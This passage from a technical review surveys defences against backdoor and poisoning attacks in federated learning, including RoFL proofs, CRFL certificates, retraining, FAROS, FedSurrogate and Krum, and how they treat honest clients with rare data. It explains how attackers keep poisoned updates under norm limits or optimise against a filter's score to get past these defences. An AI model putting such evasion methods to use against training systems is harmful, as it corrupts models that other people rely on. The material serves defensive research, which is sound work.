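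The limits are informed judgements based on surveys and discussions with experts, and they assume that the operator can keep out large numbers of fake accounts. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which gave them knowledge of real systems but also an interest in how secure those systems appear.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy, not backdoors. With plain averaging and 0.01% of clients under an attacker's full control, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%. This result is weak evidence about rare backdoors, which affect few inputs and which honest clients' data does little to counteract. The estimates of the cost of compromising phones apply to both kinds of attack.

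Wen and colleagues responded to this debate by testing attackers who take part only occasionally, and concluded that earlier work had underestimated the threat to systems protected only by norm bounds. Their attacker's 2% share is still 200 times the proposed limit for control over training. Lycklama and colleagues largely accept the argument about cost. They consider repeated attacks on tail targets a lesser concern in most real systems, because an attacker could need hundreds of thousands of compromised devices to be selected often enough.

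The argument is weaker when the clients are organisations such as banks or hospitals. These systems have between two and 100 clients, and all of them take part in every round. One malicious client among 30 would have the same 3.3% share as the attacker in the ETH study's digit experiment. Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to control training in these systems, because contracts bind the organisations and professionals maintain their software. However, an attack with rare data needs only false labels in one organisation's records.

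## Defences against small malicious updates, and their cost to honest clients

An attacker who trains with PGD can return an update no longer than an honest client's, so a length check won't reject it. The server can still enforce the length limit strictly, add noise to the global model, retrain the model on clean data, or compare the updates in more detail. All of these defences have drawbacks, some of which can affect honest clients with unusual data.

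### Proving that a hidden update is short

To clip updates, the server needs to know their lengths, which secure aggregation hides. Lycklama and colleagues solved this problem with RoFL, a protocol in which each client proves that its hidden update is within the length limit.

The protocol relies on commitments. A commitment hides a number but stops the sender from changing it later. For each parameter, the client rounds its change to a whole number w, picks a random mask r and sends the pair

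(g^w h^r, g^r),

where g and h are public elements of a group in which powers are easy to compute but very hard to reverse for large exponents. Multiplying the clients' commitments adds their exponents, so the server can work with totals without seeing any single update:

1. Each client commits to all its parameter changes and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the update is short enough without revealing it.
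2. The server checks the proofs. If one fails, it discards that update and flags the client.
3. The server multiplies the commitments, recovers the sum of the masks through secure aggregation and removes it.
4. This leaves g raised to the total change. The server can find the exponent because the total is a fairly small whole number.

In RoFL, the second number in each pair prevents an attack that the original secure aggregation protocol allows. A malicious client could use one mask in its message and supply the secrets for another, which would corrupt the total by any amount and make a length proof pointless. The server multiplies the second numbers together to check the sum of the masks, and abandons the round if the check fails.

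To prove a limit on the Euclidean norm, the client also commits to the square of each change and proves that the squares add up to less than the squared limit. This proof alone is not enough because the arithmetic wraps around at a large number. Suppose it wraps at 101 and the limit is 4. The squares of changes of 10 and 1 add up to 101, which wraps to 0, so the update would pass although its norm is about 10. The client must therefore also prove that each change is below 4. RoFL can instead limit only the size of each change, which needs no squares.

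The computation and data transfer required grow in proportion to the size of the model. With 262,000 parameters, a client needed 157 seconds per round to create the Euclidean proof on a fast machine and 514 seconds on a weak one. It sent 75 MB, 72 times as much as without any protection, and the server needed about 20 seconds to process each client. At the same rate, a client training the four-million-parameter network from the 2020 CIFAR-10 tests would need about 40 minutes per round on the fast machine and send more than a gigabyte.

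Lycklama and colleagues offer a different shortcut for each kind of limit. For a limit on single changes, the server can check a random sample of parameters, chosen after the clients have committed to their updates. If an attack pushes at least 0.5% of the parameters over the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has roughly a one in 100 million chance of missing them all. An attacker who breaks the limit in only a few parameters would probably escape detection. Sampling doesn't work for the Euclidean norm, because a single unchecked parameter could make the sum wrap around. For that limit, the clients can instead train in a random subspace with fewer free parameters, though this reduces accuracy somewhat.

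The table gives results for 48 clients training an image network with 273,000 parameters on CIFAR-10. The researchers extrapolated the second row from shorter runs.

| Protection | Time per round | Data sent in 160 rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation only | 21 s | 20 GB | 86% |
| Euclidean limit | 2,250 s | 612 GB | 85% |
| Euclidean limit, random subspace | 208 s | 90 GB | 82% |
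| Limit on single changes, random sample | 131 s | 411 GB | 85% |

The server can limit update norms to 1.5 times the median, as in the ETH attack tests. Clients report their norms openly, and a minority reporting false norms cannot move the median far. Lycklama and colleagues consider the resulting loss of privacy marginal.

RoFL lets a server enforce norm clipping under secure aggregation, but it doesn't make clipping more effective. A PGD attacker keeps its update within the norm limit, so it can produce a valid proof. In the ETH tests, the limit stopped single-shot attacks, but repeated attacks on rare targets succeeded. A client cannot prove on its own that it would pass Krum, because its Krum score depends on the other clients' updates.

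### What a certificate covers

Experiments show how a defence handles known attacks, but a new attack may be more effective. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a training method with a mathematical guarantee. For a given test input, the method certifies that the model would have predicted the same label without the attackers' changes to their training data, provided those changes were small enough.

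In each round, the server averages the updates, scales down the global model (not the individual updates) if its norm exceeds a limit ρ, and then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter. At the end of training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model, which vote on the label of each test input. Let p_A be a cautious (low) estimate of the winning label's share of the vote, and p_B a cautious (high) estimate of the runner-up's.

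The proof compares the actual training run with an imaginary one in which nobody poisoned any data. Because of the noise, each run produces a random model, and the proof measures how far apart the two distributions of models are by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if they are identical. Both runs give the same winning label if the divergence is at most

−ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²).

The two runs may differ by up to 0.32 when the vote shares are 70% and 10%, and by up to 0.75 when they are 90% and 5%, so the defence tolerates a stronger attack when the vote is clearer.

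Xie and colleagues also bound the divergence that an attack can cause. If R attackers strike together in one round and honest training continues for T more rounds, the divergence is at most

(2RL²/σ²) · Σ (α_i γ_i τ_i η_i f_i d_i)² · (2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1)^T.

For attacker i, α_i is its weight in the average, γ_i the scaling factor, τ_i the number of training steps, η_i the learning rate and f_i the poisoned share of each batch. The last term in the sum, d_i, is the size of the change to each poisoned example. L measures how strongly training reacts to changes in the data, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Combining the two formulas gives the largest d the certificate covers, called the certified radius, which halves when the scaling factor doubles.

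The final factor represents how honest training weakens an attack, but it helps only if the noise is enormous. If ρ/σ is 2, the factor is about 0.954 per round, and 100 rounds reduce the divergence to about 1% of its initial value. However, the noise on each parameter then has a standard deviation of half the norm limit for the whole model. Even in a linear digit classifier with 7,850 parameters, the norm of the noise would be about 44 times that limit. If ρ/σ is 10, the factor is so close to 1 that later rounds make no practical difference. In the experiments, longer training did not increase the largest certified radius, which Xie and colleagues attribute to numerical issues.

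The proof assumes a convex error function, meaning one with a single valley, so it does not cover neural networks. The experiments therefore use logistic regression. The proof also assumes that the attackers train normally on poisoned data and scale up the result in a single round, which excludes PGD. Xie and colleagues only outline an extension to repeated attacks. The server knows neither the number of attackers nor their scaling factor, so it has to assume values for both.

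Xie and colleagues suggest that the certificate could cover edge-case attacks by treating each rare image as a complete replacement of an ordinary one. They did not test this, and it would require a much larger radius. If black is 0 and white is 1, a trigger that turns four pixels from black to white changes the image by 2, while changing 100 pixels this way changes it by 10. An edge-case attack also needs a false label, but the value of L in their experiments is valid only if the label stays the same.

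A certified prediction can also be wrong. If the model would have misread an unusual 7 without any attack, the certificate only guarantees that the attack did not cause the mistake.

### Retraining the model after aggregation

Fenaux and colleagues argued that further training on clean data removes backdoors planted by small changes. In *Hammer and Anvil*, they combine this retraining with a filter against larger changes. Suppose the filter stops malicious updates that differ from the honest average by more than 3, and retraining removes backdoors from updates that differ by less than 2. An attacker can still succeed with an update that differs by between 2 and 3. If retraining worked up to 4, the gap would close. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences closes the gap completely, and offer experiments as evidence.

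The server retrains on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the CIFAR-10 training data, using a schedule that starts with a high learning rate. The high rate often destroyed the weights of federated models, so the researchers clipped the gradients. They trained for 100 passes and found that keeping the most accurate version was a safe choice, which is useful because a real server can't measure backdoor accuracy.

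They tested the combination against an attacker who sees all the honest updates and knows the server's rule before sending anything. Against Krum, this attacker searches the straight line between its preferred update and the honest average for the point closest to the preferred update that Krum would still select. The attacker can calculate in every round how far to move towards the honest average, whereas Wang and colleagues had to find a suitable radius by trial and error.

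The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. An attack counts as successful if backdoor accuracy reaches 50%.

| Filter | Malicious clients needed against the filter alone | Malicious clients needed against filter and retraining | Backdoor accuracy with both | Main-task accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
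| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |

Multi-Metrics scores updates on three distance measures and keeps the best 30%. Retraining without a filter failed to stop a single malicious client, which reached 87.5% backdoor accuracy.

The combinations are much stronger than their parts. Fenaux and colleagues call the first three "undefeated", but with Multi-Metrics more than a third of the target inputs still received the attacker's label. The first three also lowered main-task accuracy to between 75% and 80%, compared with 84.6% for an undefended model with eight malicious clients. Norm clipping reduced accuracy less and is the only filter in the table that RoFL can enforce under secure aggregation, but four malicious clients were enough to defeat it even with retraining.

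The main experiments don't include edge-case data. Such data would be a harder test because the server's clean images are unlikely to include a rare target. Retraining on common images might also remove what the model learned from a few honest clients' rare images, with little change in overall accuracy.

### Comparing directions and layers

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, proposed a filter that ignores length, so an attacker gains nothing by shortening the update. In each round, the server:

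1. rescales the updates so that their lengths no longer matter;
2. raises the size of every entry to a power φ and keeps its sign, which exaggerates differences between the largest entries;
3. finds a core group of clients whose updates point in the most similar directions to everyone else's, and averages that group;
4. accepts a fixed number of clients whose updates are closest in direction to this average.

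For example, the updates (1, 0.7) and (0.7, 1) are 20° apart. Squaring their entries gives (1, 0.49) and (0.49, 1), which are 38° apart. This makes a disguised update easier to find, but it also exaggerates differences between honest clients. The server therefore adjusts the power in each round:

φ = 1 + (φ_max − 1)e^(−kD),

where D measures how unevenly the updates are spread around their average direction, and k controls how quickly the power falls. If the updates are all about equally close to the average, D is near zero and the server uses almost the maximum power. If D is large, φ is close to 1 and the entries hardly change.

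Hu and colleagues tested FAROS against the PGD attack with edge-case data, in a simulation where the server selected 20 of 200 clients per round. Scope, an earlier defence, uses a fixed power.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: backdoor accuracy | CIFAR-10: main-task accuracy | EMNIST: backdoor accuracy | EMNIST: main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 63.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 99.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 56.7% | 85.9% | 30.0% | 97.4% |
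| Weak differential privacy | 15.8% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 98.7% |
| Scope | 5.1% | 85.1% | 16.1% | 98.4% |
| FAROS | 2.7% | 85.9% | 3.8% | 98.8% |

The paper's text gives different backdoor accuracies for FAROS, 4.67% on CIFAR-10 and 5.78% on EMNIST, and 6.12% for Scope on EMNIST. FAROS nearly stops the attack by either set of figures, but its advantage over Scope on EMNIST is 0.34 percentage points by the text's figures and 12 points by the other set.

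The attacker in these tests had not trained against FAROS. Fenaux and colleagues broke several filters by including the filter's score in the malicious training objective, and FAROS may have the same weakness. FAROS also accepts a fixed number of clients each round, so if there are more honest clients than that, it rejects some of them even when nobody attacks. Hu and colleagues do not report how many honest clients it rejected.

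In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) are mainly concerned with the wrongful rejection of honest clients. They observe that a backdoor tends to be concentrated in a few layers of the network, so comparing whole updates hides it among millions of harmless changes. The server calculates how much the clients' updates differ in direction at each layer and picks the five layers where they differ most. It then groups the clients by their updates to those layers, trusts the largest group and treats the others as suspects.

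A second check can clear clients who were wrongly suspected and remove clients who were wrongly trusted. The server scores how well each client's model aligns with the average update, and combines the scores over many rounds so that one odd round is not enough to judge a client malicious. The paper is unclear about how these scores are used, because it describes a high score as a sign of honesty but then clears the suspects with low scores.

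The server keeps part of each remaining suspect's update. It replaces the five suspicious layers with those of the most similar trusted client and gives the repaired model a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for a trusted client and 0.7 for a cleared one.

In the main tests, with four malicious clients out of 20, FedSurrogate kept backdoor accuracy at or below 2.1% and wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 9.1% of honest clients, while FLAME wrongly flagged 31% to 32%. FedSurrogate wrongly flagged 16.4% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker poisoned only the layers most important to the backdoor. Backdoor accuracy under FedSurrogate reached 75% when 45% of the clients were malicious.

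All of these backdoors used pixel patterns. A backdoor that targets rare natural images might not produce the same disagreement between layers, particularly if the attacker trains on those images in the ordinary way. If FedSurrogate flags an honest client that has such images, it replaces the layers in which that client differs most from the others, and those may be the layers where the model would have learned from the images.

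### When Krum rejects honest clients

To measure the effect on honest clients, Wang and colleagues ran a CIFAR-10 experiment in which they divided the Southwest aircraft images between the attacker and ten of the 200 honest clients, whose images had the correct label. They then counted how often Krum and Multi-Krum accepted each client's update.

Krum never selected any of the ten in 500 rounds. A random choice would have picked one of them about 25 times, so chance doesn't explain the result.

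Multi-Krum sometimes accepted updates from the ten clients with aircraft images, but less often than those from other clients. Wang and colleagues explain that it discards too few updates to reject all of the ten when the server selects several in the same round. When the server selects one of them, there is about a one in three chance that it also selects another.

Adding noise to the global model weakened the backdoor at the higher noise levels, but accuracy then fell further on correctly labelled Southwest aircraft than on ordinary test images or ordinary aircraft. If the model labels fewer Southwest aircraft "truck" and fewer of them "airplane", it must be assigning more of them to other classes.

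### Measuring unequal accuracy

A second experiment measured the effect on accuracy. In every round, 91 honest clients took part with random subsets of CIFAR-10. One of them also held 588 correctly labelled photographs of aircraft from another airline, WOW. A data-only attacker with the mislabelled photographs of Southwest aircraft took part in 50 consecutive rounds.

Wang and colleagues measured fairness by the accuracy parity ratio:

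min p_i / max p_i,

where p_i is the global model's accuracy on client i's data. If three clients have accuracies of 90%, 85% and 45%, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that the model works equally well for everyone, and a ratio near 0 means that it fails at least one client almost completely. The ratio depends only on the two extremes, and says nothing about overall quality. A model with 10% accuracy for every client would score a perfect 1.

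Krum rejected both the attacker and the client with the WOW aircraft because their updates differed too much from the others. Backdoor accuracy stayed low, but the model could not classify the WOW aircraft, and the parity ratio was also low. Wang and colleagues give the values only as a curve, but a rough calculation shows the likely effect. If the 50,000 training images were split evenly, each client would have about 550, and the client with WOW aircraft about 1,140. A model that classified 80% of that client's ordinary images correctly and all its WOW images incorrectly would have an accuracy of about 39% on its data. If the client with the highest accuracy had 85%, the parity ratio would be about 0.45.

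The experiment is weaker evidence against distance filters than it first appears. Krum selects one of 92 updates per round, so a random choice would have a 58% chance of never picking a particular client in 50 rounds. Some of the unfairness may come from discarding the other 91 updates, rather than from how Krum chooses which one to keep. The client with WOW aircraft would also have had about twice as much data as the others, and clients with more data tend to send updates with larger norms. Comparing the result with Multi-Krum, and with a client that had 588 extra ordinary images, would separate these explanations.

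### Why a true label can look as suspicious as a false one

A simplified calculation shows why filters have trouble with rare data. Suppose a network chooses between "airplane" and "truck", and a client takes one training step on a single image. The change to the last layer is proportional to

(y − p)xᵀ,

where y is the label written as (1, 0) for "airplane" or (0, 1) for "truck", p contains the model's current probabilities and x is the network's representation of the image. If x has length 1 and the learning rate is 1, the update for a picture of an aircraft has the following norm:

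| Model's current probability of "airplane" | Update norm with the true label | Update norm with the false label |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.14 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 1.27 | 0.14 |

If the model already recognises the aircraft in an image, training on that image with a false label produces a much longer update than training with the correct label, and a filter can catch it. If the model is undecided, the two updates have the same length and point in opposite directions. If no other client has a similar image, the other clients' updates may be at right angles to both. Krum then gives the two updates the same score because they are equally far from the others, and a filter that compares directions cannot tell them apart either.

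If the model is confidently wrong about an image, the honest client sends a longer update than the attacker and looks more suspicious. The server is then most likely to reject the client whose data would correct the model most. The attacker can also shorten its update with PGD, while an honest client following the normal procedure does not. To choose between the two updates, the server would need to know what the image shows, but it has neither the image nor similar ones from other clients.

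Norm clipping is gentler on honest clients. If an honest client's update is three times the median length and the limit is 1.5 times the median, clipping halves the update. The model can still learn from that client, only more slowly, and it can learn from a persistent attacker in the same way.

### Whether newer defences were tested for this cost

None of the main experiments in the papers on these five defences gave some honest clients rare images with correct labels and measured what happened to them:

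| Defence | Attack with edge-case data | Reported effect on honest clients |
|---|---|---|
| RoFL's norm limit | Yes, single-shot and repeated | Overall accuracy, time and data sent |
| CRFL | No | Overall accuracy |
| Hammer and Anvil | No | Overall accuracy |
| FAROS | Yes, with PGD | Overall accuracy and running time |
| FedSurrogate | No | Overall accuracy and share of honest clients flagged |

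Abacha and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Fenaux and colleagues tested clients with different mixtures of data by giving them unequal shares of the standard classes. One client might have many aircraft images and another only a few, but several would still have ordinary aircraft. This is a useful test of whether a filter tolerates variety, but filtering is harder when only one client has a certain kind of image.

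Overall accuracy can't show whether a defence excludes honest clients with rare images, because those images hardly affect it. The share of honest clients flagged is more informative, but it is an average, so it can hide the repeated exclusion of the same client. FedSurrogate's tests had 16 honest clients. If the server rejected the same one in every round and always accepted the other 15, the reported share would be 6.25%, which is within the range that Abacha and colleagues found. Counting acceptances for each client, as Wang and colleagues did for Krum, would reveal this.
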